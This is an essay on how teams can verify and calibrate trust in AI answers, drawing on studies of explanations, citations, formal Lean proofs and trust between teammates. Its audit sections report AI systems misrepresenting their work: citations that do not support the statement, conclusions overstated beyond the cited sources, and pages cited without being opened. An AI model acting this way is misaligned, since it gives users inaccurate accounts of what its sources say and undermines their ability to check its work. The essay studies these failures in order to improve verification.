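An explanation can be useful without being complete. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of the route would often be enough, because finding the rest is much easier than finding the whole route.

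The same explanation is nearly useless if the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest one. A line to the exit it names shows that a route exists and how long it is, but not how far away the other two exits are. Fok and Weld predict that people would gain nothing from this line, but that people and AI together would do better than either alone if the AI showed the shortest route to each exit. They did not test these predictions.

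With three lines of 20, 26 and 31 squares, the person could confirm those lengths but still could not tell whether the second exit also has a 15-square route that the AI missed. To rule that out, they would have to search the maze for routes shorter than 20 squares, which is less work than solving it from scratch but may still be a lot.

Choosing a pilot is like the maze with several exits. A list of Gamma's seven strengths and three weaknesses doesn't show that Gamma is best, because a rival might have eight strengths and two weaknesses. The team needs the facts about every candidate and some assurance that no facts are missing. A list alone can't provide that assurance, because a list of six facts about each candidate looks as complete as a list of ten.

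Computer scientists study the same gap between finding an answer and checking it. One example is deciding whether a network of points joined by lines can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A network of 50 points has 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, or about 7 × 10²³. Some methods avoid trying them all, but no known method is fast on every large network. Checking a given colouring takes only one comparison per line.

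Computer scientists call such a colouring a certificate. Like the path in the maze, it proves only that a solution exists, in this case that three colours are enough. Nobody knows an equally short kind of proof for every network where they are not. Fok and Weld's comparison with mazes is loose, since a computer solves an ordinary maze almost instantly, but the person who has to check the answer does not.

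### Provable answers and matters of judgement

Psychologists had a word for checkable answers well before they studied AI. In the 1980s, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues called an answer demonstrable if a member who has it can prove it to the rest of the group. Fok and Weld, who regard this as the same idea as verifiability, list the four conditions it requires:

1. The group agrees on a system for solving the problem, such as algebra or the vocabulary of a language.
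2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution.
4. The member with the correct answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The professorship task fully met the first condition because the researchers told everyone the rule for picking the best candidate, so a group with all the ratings had no grounds for disagreement. The pilot task met it less clearly. Participants could not see Alex's rule for weighing attributes, so someone could accept all 40 facts and still argue that a know-all would be a dangerous pilot. This may be one reason why some teams with the fully informed Alex still chose wrongly. Teams that relied on the partly informed Alex's list also failed the second condition.

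Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale by how demonstrable their answers are. The scale runs from "intellective" tasks, such as a sum or a logic puzzle, to "judgemental" tasks, such as awarding a prize for the best painting, which have no correct answer. On an intellective task, one member with the right answer can be enough to win over the group. As answers become less demonstrable, it takes more members to do so.

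This scale matters for an AI team member, which may well be the only member with the right answer. It can show the steps of a puzzle for the others to follow, but on a matter of judgement it needs teammates who already agree with it or are willing to trust it. Laughlin's findings come from groups of people and may not fully apply to human-AI teams, because the people in those teams usually keep responsibility for the final decision, as Fok and Weld note.

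### Forecasts, diagnoses and hiring choices

Most decisions at work are harder to verify than a sum but easier to verify than the choice of winner for a painting prize. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver late. The team cannot verify this when it has to decide, and the outcome won't show whether the estimate was right either, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. An adviser who sees only the records has to make the same prediction for both, and will be wrong about one.

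The team can check what went into the forecast, such as how often the supplier was late last year. It can also compare the AI's past forecasts with what happened. If the AI gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred separate events, about 70 should happen, and a count below 60 or above 80 would be a reason to doubt its forecasts. A good record is evidence that the AI forecasts well in general, but its forecast about this supplier could still be poor.

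Medical answers differ in how far a doctor can check them. If an AI reports a tumour on a prostate scan and marks its location, a radiologist can check that spot because they know where the prostate lies in the image and how tumours tend to look. A patient looking at the same mark learns very little. Even a radiologist can't conclude from an unmarked scan that there is no tumour. A biopsy is more reliable, but it takes longer and requires cutting or piercing the patient.

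Even after treating a patient, doctors may be unable to verify which treatment was best, because they never see how the same patient would have fared on another. Treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is among the 21 tasks in the table where explanations neither allowed verification nor helped people and AI together outperform either alone.

A hiring choice involves several kinds of claim. An airline can confirm a pilot's licence and flying hours from records. How much weight to give flying hours relative to temperament is a judgement, and whether the pilot will do well is a forecast. The airline also never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. The pilot task removed most of these difficulties by using invented candidates whose attributes mattered about equally. This was sensible, because an experiment on accuracy needs a correct answer, but it made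 a complete list of facts much more useful for verifying the recommendation than it would be in a real appointment. A team will usually do better to ask which of an AI's claims it can verify than whether the whole answer is verifiable.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A reader can in principle check every step of a mathematical proof, but this may take months. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. The AI company Anthropic recounts that Andrew Wiles presented a proof of the theorem in June 1993, and that two months into an intensive check, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

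In August 2026, a team of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. They wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude described the result as "not readable as mathematics". The proof is close to useless as an explanation, but a large computer can check all of it in about six hours.

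To check the proof, the team first recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, because the platform on which the agents worked had tested each one separately, on the assumption that the theorems it relied on were correct. The team then built the whole proof as a single project, which would have failed if the proof had skipped a step or used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, it ran two checkers written by other people, one of which is an independent version of Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs.

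Such precautions are worthwhile because the checker can have faults too. In July 2026, according to the release notes for Lean (2026), its developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a false theorem. The independent checker did not have this bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short bogus proof that Lean displayed as correct. The kernel was not at fault, and listing the proof's axioms would have revealed an extra one.

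Even an expert may be unable to check an answer without the right equipment. Anthropic asked the blogger who writes Xena, which covers mathematics in Lean, to look at the Fermat proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the blogger ran out of memory almost at once and refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

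Lean can verify that a proof proves a given statement, but a human reader has to judge whether that statement is the one people had in mind. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero as well as the positive whole numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, though nobody could prove it.

This part of the check was easy for Anthropic's proof. The theorem fits on one line, and one of the outside programs confirmed that the line matched a reference version that relies only on Mathlib, a library whose definitions human experts have checked. The agents also wrote many definitions of their own, but the final statement uses none of them, so a flaw in them could not have changed what the theorem means.

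People cannot always assume such a match. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, Xena reports, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper about a problem open since 1960, the main Lean result is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume the code covers its main theorem.

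The classification of finite simple groups shows how much work it can take to check a statement. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* uses the theorem's history to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days to prove the theorem in 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

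In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues confirmed the theorem by computer, but their proof had to depart from the published record at 34 notable points. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where they report an issue in a published argument and avoided it by taking another route. Specialists had relied on this work for decades, so the computer check clearly gave them assurance beyond their trust in one another.

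To state the theorem, however, someone has to define everything on the list, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no larger family. The blog Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, in a library that AI wrote. By mid-November 2026, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thought the proof's existence was by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

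That is good evidence against many kinds of mistake. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove, like the version of Fermat's theorem that allowed zero. A definition that was too broad would be harder to notice, because it would let extra groups onto the list and make the theorem easier to prove. Someone who knows the groups has to read the definitions to rule that out.

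## Sources, explanations and other aids to checking

Few statements in a meeting come with a proof that a computer can check. Designers can still attach things that make a statement easier for people to check. Suppose an AI tells the committee choosing a pilot that Gamma has flown 6,000 hours. Seven features of its answer could help:

| Feature | What a reader can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
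| A link to a source | Whether the source exists and, after reading it, whether it supports the statement | Whether the source is right, and whether other sources disagree |
| The exact supporting passage | Whether those words support the statement | Whether the AI quoted them correctly, and whether the surrounding text changes their meaning |
| A stated reason | Whether the conclusion follows from the reason | Whether the reason is true |
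| A visible inconsistency | That the AI has got at least one thing wrong | Which thing, and whether an answer without contradictions is right |
| A stated confidence | Which statements to check first, if the AI's confidence has matched its accuracy in the past | Whether this statement is true |
| A description of where the AI tends to fail | Whether the AI often gets this kind of statement wrong | Whether it is wrong this time |
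| The name of a teammate who holds the same fact | Whom to ask, and whether that person agrees | Whether the AI and the teammate rely on the same mistaken source |

Links, passages and colleagues let a reader compare the AI's statement with an outside source. A reason or a confidence score comes from the same system as the statement, so it may repeat the same mistake. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that asking the AI to confirm its answer has the same weakness.

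Questioning an AI's answers can achieve little. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then go through the questions again using follow-up prompts, such as challenging the answer or asking for more detail. Participants changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19.

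### What explanations and links did to reliance

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from "Theta", an invented AI. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

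Theta gave each participant eight answers, four right and four wrong. The answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links, with one right and one wrong answer in each format.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
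| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column follows from the other two, since half of Theta's answers were wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, by 11 percentage points when it was right and almost 5 when it was wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.002), although the 6-point rise on its own could be due to chance.

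Most people still accepted most of Theta's wrong answers. Even with links alone, which reduced this the most, 68% agreed. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one.

Which combination works best depends on how often the AI is right. Kim and colleagues point out that if an AI is much more accurate than its users, people can be less accurate with links alone than with links and an explanation. Based on the percentages in the table, links with an explanation do better than links alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would be correct about 69% of the time with links alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. This assumes that people would treat a better AI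 as they treated Theta. All three figures are well below the 90% they would get by always agreeing with the AI.

All the links in this experiment were real and relevant, and most led to accurate information, but most participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

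Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

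The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions could account for the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help with answers like the one about Brazil, but an AI that had both populations wrong could still give a consistent explanation.

### The exact passage or a stated reason

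Theta's links led to whole web pages, which take time to read. An AI can instead show the relevant passage or explain why the source supports its answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in a study of 162 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals. About 70% of the extracted facts were correct.

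A third of the participants could consult the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer, and the rest saw an explanation by an AI. People with the whole article accepted 71.5% of the answers, those with the paragraphs 64.7% and those with an explanation 86.5%. Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups (81% to 86%), but they made different mistakes.

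Judging from the averages, people caught about 81% of the wrong answers when given passages, 74% when given the whole article and only 41% when given an explanation. Those with explanations kept their overall accuracy up by accepting nearly all the right answers (about 98%), while those with passages wrongly rejected about 16% of them. An organisation that mainly wants to catch errors should therefore prefer passages, despite the false alarms.

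Irons and colleagues' study put explanations at an unfair disadvantage. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. An AI that argued both for and against each answer might do better, and the researchers propose testing this. Their result still fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer.

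For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people did best with the whole text, although its lead over passages could be due to chance. Selecting the evidence well can help. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a system that puts the most useful sentences first, so that readers can stop once they have enough. People who used it read fewer sentences and judged claims more accurately.

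In an experiment in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people took over 40% longer to check a paraphrase against its source than to check a direct quotation.

Highlighting can make people less critical of an AI's answers. *HoT* (2025) had 63 students judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlights marked the facts from the question that the AI had used. With highlights, students decided faster and recognised right answers more often, but they were worse at spotting wrong ones. A highlight shows that the AI used a fact, but the AI may still have used it badly.

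### Confidence, known weaknesses and colleagues

An AI's stated confidence can help a team decide what to check first. Some systems mark the words or sentences a model is unsure about, so readers need not check everything. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents such a system, warns that people may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the same question repeatedly and see if the answers agree. A model that makes the same false claim every time will look certain, so this method fails on the mistakes readers most need help with.

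General warnings about AI errors do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compares 18 studies of how people deal with such errors. In one, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that these helped people catch errors in all three kinds of task where Cabrera and colleagues tried them. However, writing such a description requires testing the system to find out where it fails.

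None of the 18 studies tests having the AI name a teammate who holds the same fact. The argument for doing so comes from the pilot task, where the others would have known whom to ask if the fully informed Alex had named the member who had read each unshared fact. The AI would need to know who has which information, as the group facilitator in the professorship task did. Naming a teammate would be misleading if that teammate had learned the fact from the AI.

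### How citations fail

Links helped Kim and colleagues' participants partly because the linked pages were accurate and relevant. Everyday systems are less reliable. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI models with web search 11,200 real questions from the Stack Exchange forums. They then checked 761,495 pairs, each made up of a model's statement and a page it cited, for three types of failure.

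| Type of failure | An example from the audit | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the page does not support the statement | Details of an image-recognition model, with a link to a tutorial that lacks them | 30.6% |
| Suitability: this type of source is not credible enough for the subject | A fitness app's blog, cited for medical advice on exercise after giving blood | 27.1% |
| Alignment: the purpose of the page conflicts with what the user needs | A probiotics seller's blog, cited on whether probiotics prevent illness | 5.1% |

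For the fidelity figure, Seo and colleagues used a five-level scale and counted only the lowest two levels as failures. These were "fabricated" (24.5%), where they found no support on the page, and "misattributed" (6.1%), where the page had only loosely related content. They did not count as failures the statements that dropped an important qualification (7.1%) or contradicted the page (1.1%). Only 61.2% of the citations fully supported the statement.

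The suitability figure needs a different caution because it depends on the type of source, not on whether the source is right. The fitness blog failed on suitability even though the AI had repeated its advice almost word for word, and the audit didn't show that the advice was bad.

OpenAI's GPT-5 usually cited suitable sources (8.0% of its citations failed this test) but often made claims that went beyond them (42.3% failed). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cited unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but went beyond its sources less often (12.3%). The difference in how closely the models kept to their sources may partly reflect the method. Anthropic's software marks which text belongs to a citation, but for OpenAI's models the researchers took two sentences around each link, which could include claims the link was not meant to support.

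Other audits report different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which between 78% and 94% of citations supported the claim, depending on the system. The audits differ in their questions, models and definitions of support, so neither set of figures gives a general failure rate.

One of Seo and colleagues' cases shows how a real and relevant link can fail to support a claim. A user asked what "significant" would have to mean for it to be true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 considered the possibility that it meant only death, said that about 99.4% of those infected did not die, and linked to a page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths,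 but the 99.4% figure does not appear on it, and the audit classed the statement as fabricated.

Yet 921,000 divided by 146.6 million is 0.63%, so about 99.4% of those infected survived. This number follows from the page's figures, but a reader who searched the page for it would not find it and might reject a correct statement. GPT-5 could have prevented this by giving both estimates and showing the division. The case also suggests that some of the statements the audit calls fabricated are sound conclusions whose reasoning the AI did not show. The link to the image-recognition tutorial can't be defended this way, because the details in that answer were correct but came from a different publication.

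A statement without a link may still be supported. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims in chatbot answers matched pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. Claims that matched none of the retrieved pages were less accurate on average.

For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine chat systems in July 2025 and rated the quality of the 1,517 references the systems returned. A reference could earn up to four points each for being current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average, 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65.

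These qualities do not always go together. References from Alibaba's Qwen had the second-highest average for authority but the lowest for relevance. A team that judges references by the institution behind them could easily miss their low relevance. All nine systems placed references in the text, and seven let the reader preview a reference without leaving the answer by moving the cursor over it. None of the scores measures whether a reference supports the particular sentence it follows, so a high average cannot replace the kind of comparison that Seo and colleagues made.

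Newer models still have trouble with conclusions that draw on several sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked research reports by seven AI systems for conclusions that were stronger or broader than the cited documents justified. It found this problem in roughly a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, half of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and nine-tenths of those from Google's Gemini Deep Research. An AI did the scoring, and a human judge who reviewed a sample agreed with only 62% of the problems it flagged, so the true rates may be lower.

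One reason is that the systems often cite pages they have not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which can leave out qualifications in the full text. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the systems to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet, but either step alone was much less effective.

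*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as AI systems searched more deeply, their cited statements became less accurate, while simpler measures of citation quality stayed about the same. A team that checks only whether the links work and look relevant would miss the decline.

### A checkable sentence about a candidate

Suppose the AI tells the selection committee: "Gamma copes well with emergencies." The committee cannot check this as it stands, because it is a judgement and the AI has not said what it is based on. A checkable contribution might read:

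> In a simulator test on 12 March, Gamma handled an engine failure without help. On page 3 of the report, the examiner wrote, "Completed all steps unprompted." The AI worked from a scan of handwriting, which it sometimes misreads, but Dana has the signed original. In a 2024 reference, a former captain called Gamma hesitant under pressure. The files contain no simulator reports for the other three candidates.

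The opening sentence replaces the judgement with an event the examiner saw. The committee can then decide for itself whether one good test shows that Gamma copes well with emergencies. Anyone who has the report can use the quotation, date and page number to check the claim in a few seconds.

Dana can confirm the wording from the original. Confirming it this way is worth more than agreeing from memory, and much more than agreeing based on the AI's summary. Because the AI mentioned the handwriting, Dana also knows to look closely at the last word. If the examiner actually wrote "when prompted", the report would count against Gamma.

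Without the captain's remark about missing reports, the committee could mistake a gap in the files for a difference between the pilots.

The AI gives no percentage for its confidence. A figure such as 90% would help only if the committee knew how often the AI had been right about similar reports. Six sentences per fact is also a lot to hear when there are four candidates. In a meeting, the AI could say that Gamma passed the test but that a former captain had doubts, and show the quotation, Dana's name and the two warnings on the screen.

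## Does verifiability create trust?

Zercher and colleagues expect verifiable knowledge to improve decisions by increasing trust. For this to happen, people must check the AI's statements, trust it more when the statements prove correct, accept its correct advice as a result, and so choose correctly more often.

The evidence for the first two steps is weak, because people seldom check and citations can raise trust even when nobody looks at them. The last two steps work only if the AI deserves the trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates warranted from unwarranted trust. Ferrario and Loi (2022) explain in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test for this by making an AI more or less reliable and seeing whether trust changes to match.

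### Citations that nobody checks

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own on a website that answered using GPT-4. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The citations were small numbers, and moving the mouse over one displayed a web address. Some participants got valid citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got random ones, taken from searches for earlier participants' questions.

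GPT-4 wrote each answer before the search, so the citations could not have made the answers more accurate. If people trusted cited answers more, it had to be because of how the citations looked or what they learned by checking them.

Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The small difference between one and five could be chance. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points and randomness took away 0.27, so random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points. Judging from the spread of the ratings, a gain this small could easily be chance.

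*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence that bad citations can raise trust. In an experiment with a large sample representative of the US population, links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search results, even when they were incorrect or the AI had made them up.

Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). This figure overstates how often they verified answers, because moving the mouse over a citation counted as a check. Doing so showed the address but not whether the page supported the answer, and some of these movements may have been accidental. Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one, perhaps partly because accidental checks were more likely with five citations.

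Successful checks therefore cannot explain most of the extra trust. Ding and colleagues suggest that a citation works as social proof, a sign that someone else supports the answer. This resembles social validation in a group, except that nobody has confirmed the answer when the citation is random.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This correlation could arise, for example, because people checked answers they already doubted or because an odd-looking address put them off. Ratings on later questions did not change significantly after a check, even among people whose citations were random. So there is no sign that checking damaged trust in the system or that a passed check increased it, but 193 checks are too few to rule out a modest effect either way.

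### Baier's account of trust

Some philosophers would expect checking to conflict with trust. Much of their discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which describes trust as accepting that another person could harm you while not expecting them to. On this account, you trust someone with something you care about and leave them some freedom to decide how to look after it.

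In one of Baier's examples, a householder with blocked drains cannot list the methods the plumber may use, because anyone who could write that list would have little need for a plumber. The plumber's freedom to choose makes the help valuable, but it also lets a bad plumber do damage and pass it off as an honest attempt at a repair.

Later writers put the point in terms of monitoring. Ferrario and Loi use "trust as anti-monitoring" for the view that trusting someone means being willing to rely on them with little or no supervision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests more cautiously that, beyond some threshold, monitoring someone more means trusting them less. Baier wrote mainly about discretion, but called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots.

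Making an AI's knowledge easier to check might replace trust instead of creating it, because a team that checks every statement doesn't need to trust the AI. Links for checking those statements are also of no use to a team that already trusts the AI completely.

It is also debatable whether people can trust an AI at all in Baier's sense, which involves relying on someone's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular habits, could have been disappointed if he overslept, but not betrayed. A team that relies on an AI because it is usually right seems closer to those neighbours. The anti-monitoring view avoids this difficulty by leaving out good will. It also makes trust easier to measure, since researchers can count how often people check.

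### How checking can support trust

*When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* (Gordon, 2022) argues that monitoring and trust do not always conflict. Parents who watch their babysitter over a video link do not seem to trust the babysitter that evening. But trusting someone with a particular task is different from trusting them in general, and a person can earn general trust by doing a series of tasks well. Watching the babysitter one evening could let the parents leave the camera off next time.

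Checking can also help restore trust. In Gordon's main example, Alice discovers that her partner, Sam, has been having an affair. Sam's promise to end it gives Alice little reassurance because Sam has already lied, but evidence that the affair is over may help her trust Sam again. Similarly, a team has little reason to accept assurances from an AI that has misled it, but could learn something from checking the AI's next twenty answers.

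Gordon also considers a person who happens to see a reliable relative carrying out a task. This does not harm trust unless the person is watching out of suspicion. Members of the pilot teams were often in this position. When Alex mentioned a fact they had read, they could recognise it as true without setting out to check it. If verifiability did raise trust in that experiment, recognising facts this way is a more plausible reason than deliberate checking.

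Baier, too, allowed some checking. According to the book chapter *Baier's Hume*, she lists both constant testing and refusing to test at all for fear of giving offence among the ways trust goes wrong.

A record of passed checks can justify trust in unchecked statements, but it takes more checks than people might expect. If an AI gets one fact in ten wrong, a team that checks 20 facts at random has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finding no errors, so a perfect score would not rule out such an AI. The team would need 29 checks to bring that chance below 5%. If it checks only the statements that are easiest to look up, it learns little about the others.

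The record also has to cover the kind of statement the team is deciding whether to trust. Confirming every fact from the partly informed Alex would not have justified a team in concluding that its choice of pilot was probably right too.

Merely being able to check a statement is a weaker basis for trust. It gives people a reason to believe an unchecked statement only if someone would probably have caught a false one and done something about it. A company might meet this condition by testing its AI's citations before each release. The random citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues clearly did not meet it, since anyone could have checked them but few people did.

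Sometimes the person who checks and the person who trusts are different people. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations do not contribute to a doctor's own justified trust in a medical AI, but may contribute to the public's trust in the doctor and the AI together. Patients can then trust the pair partly because the doctor does not trust the AI completely. An airline that acts on its selection committee's advice similarly depends on the committee to check the AI, and would gain nothing from a committee that trusted the AI so much that it stopped checking.

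### Two standards for relying on an AI

Trust affects a decision only if it changes how people use the AI's advice, and it does not always do that. Ding and colleagues measured trust but not reliance, and they cite earlier research in which people trusted an AI more without following its advice more often.

When people accept more advice, some of it may be wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) mentions research from Wharton, a US business school, in which people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time and were more confident than people working without AI. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links reduced agreement with wrong ones.

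Researchers therefore often aim for "appropriate reliance" instead of more trust. Fok and Weld point out that this phrase covers two standards. Under outcome-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately if they accept the AI's recommendation when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Under strategy-graded reliance, they should accept the recommendation when they can expect the AI to do better than they would.

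Fok and Weld prefer the second standard because nobody can apply the first until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment failed. In another example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, the outcome standard would count the person's decision as a mistake, although they had good reason to make it.

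People can rely on an AI perfectly by the outcome standard and still make bad decisions. In Fok and Weld's example, Avery and Blake use an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly, but they can always recognise when it is right. Both accept the correct labels and label the other images themselves.

| | Avery | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 80% | 50% |
| Images the AI gets right | 10% | 10% |
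| Images the AI gets wrong but the person gets right | 90% × 80% = 72% | 90% × 50% = 45% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 82% | 55% |

Avery and Blake both use the AI's advice as well as anyone could, yet Avery ends up 27 percentage points more accurate. A researcher who measured only how well they relied on the AI would miss this difference. Both also achieve complementary performance. The calculation assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right about images they find easy and images they find hard. If the AI recognised only images that Avery would have got right anyway, Avery would stay at 80%.

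The example also shows that verifiability can improve decisions without creating much trust. Nobody should generally trust an AI that is wrong nine times out of ten, but Avery and Blake both benefit from it because they can recognise its correct answers. By contrast, the AI that is right 99.999% of the time deserves trust even if people cannot verify its individual answers, provided they have good evidence for that figure.

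The expected-performance standard depends on what people know about the AI. If they know only its overall accuracy, the best they can do is always follow either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is right more often, so they cannot do better than both. Knowing what kinds of mistakes the AI makes allows a better strategy. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that hardly ever raises a false alarm. A person can accept its positive findings and focus on the negative ones. But if people misjudge the AI's accuracy, following this standard can make their decisions worse.

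The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same team. Judged by outcome, the nine teams that followed the partly informed Alex relied on it too much. But following it may have been reasonable judged by expected performance, because nobody had told them how little Alex knew. Telling them could have improved their reliance without making any facts easier to check.

### Trust between teammates

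Team members have to decide whether to trust each other as well as the AI. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, ran two experiments on this, one with 247 teams of two and one with 106 teams of three. The teams, made up mostly of students, designed a fitness app over text chat. They made six decisions about a version for students and six about a version for people over 65, choosing from three options each time.

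For each decision, only one member's instructions contained the information that identified the right option, and members could not look back at their instructions. So each person depended on their partner's word for half the decisions in a team of two, and on their teammates' word for two-thirds in a team of three.

The "AI" in every team was a participant who played the software developer and had practised writing the way people would expect a chatbot to write. Georganta and Ulfert told some teams that this member was an AI and others that it was human. The experiments therefore tested how people respond to the label, while the teammate's real abilities stayed roughly constant.

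| | Told the teammate was an AI | Told the teammate was human |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the teammate's competence and reliability, teams of two (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| The same, teams of three | 3.93 | 3.95 |

In teams of two, people had less confidence in a teammate they believed was an AI, although the teams performed equally well. In teams of three, there was almost no difference in confidence. That experiment was smaller, but its results make a gap as large as the one in teams of two unlikely. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a person paired with a single AI may find it harder to feel part of a team.

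They also measured trust in the team as a whole. In teams of three, people who trusted their individual teammates more during the first half of the task tended to trust the team more at the end. This was true whether or not they thought one teammate was an AI.

Team trust was only weakly related to team performance. The correlation was 0.10 in teams of two and 0.06 in teams of three, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. In teams of two, confidence in the partner's competence was slightly more closely related to performance (0.18), but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation between teams.

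There are two reasons to interpret these low figures cautiously. Most teams did well, which left less room for trust to make a difference. The team trust questionnaire also covered matters such as whether members considered each other's feelings, which may have little effect on choosing the right reminder settings for an app.

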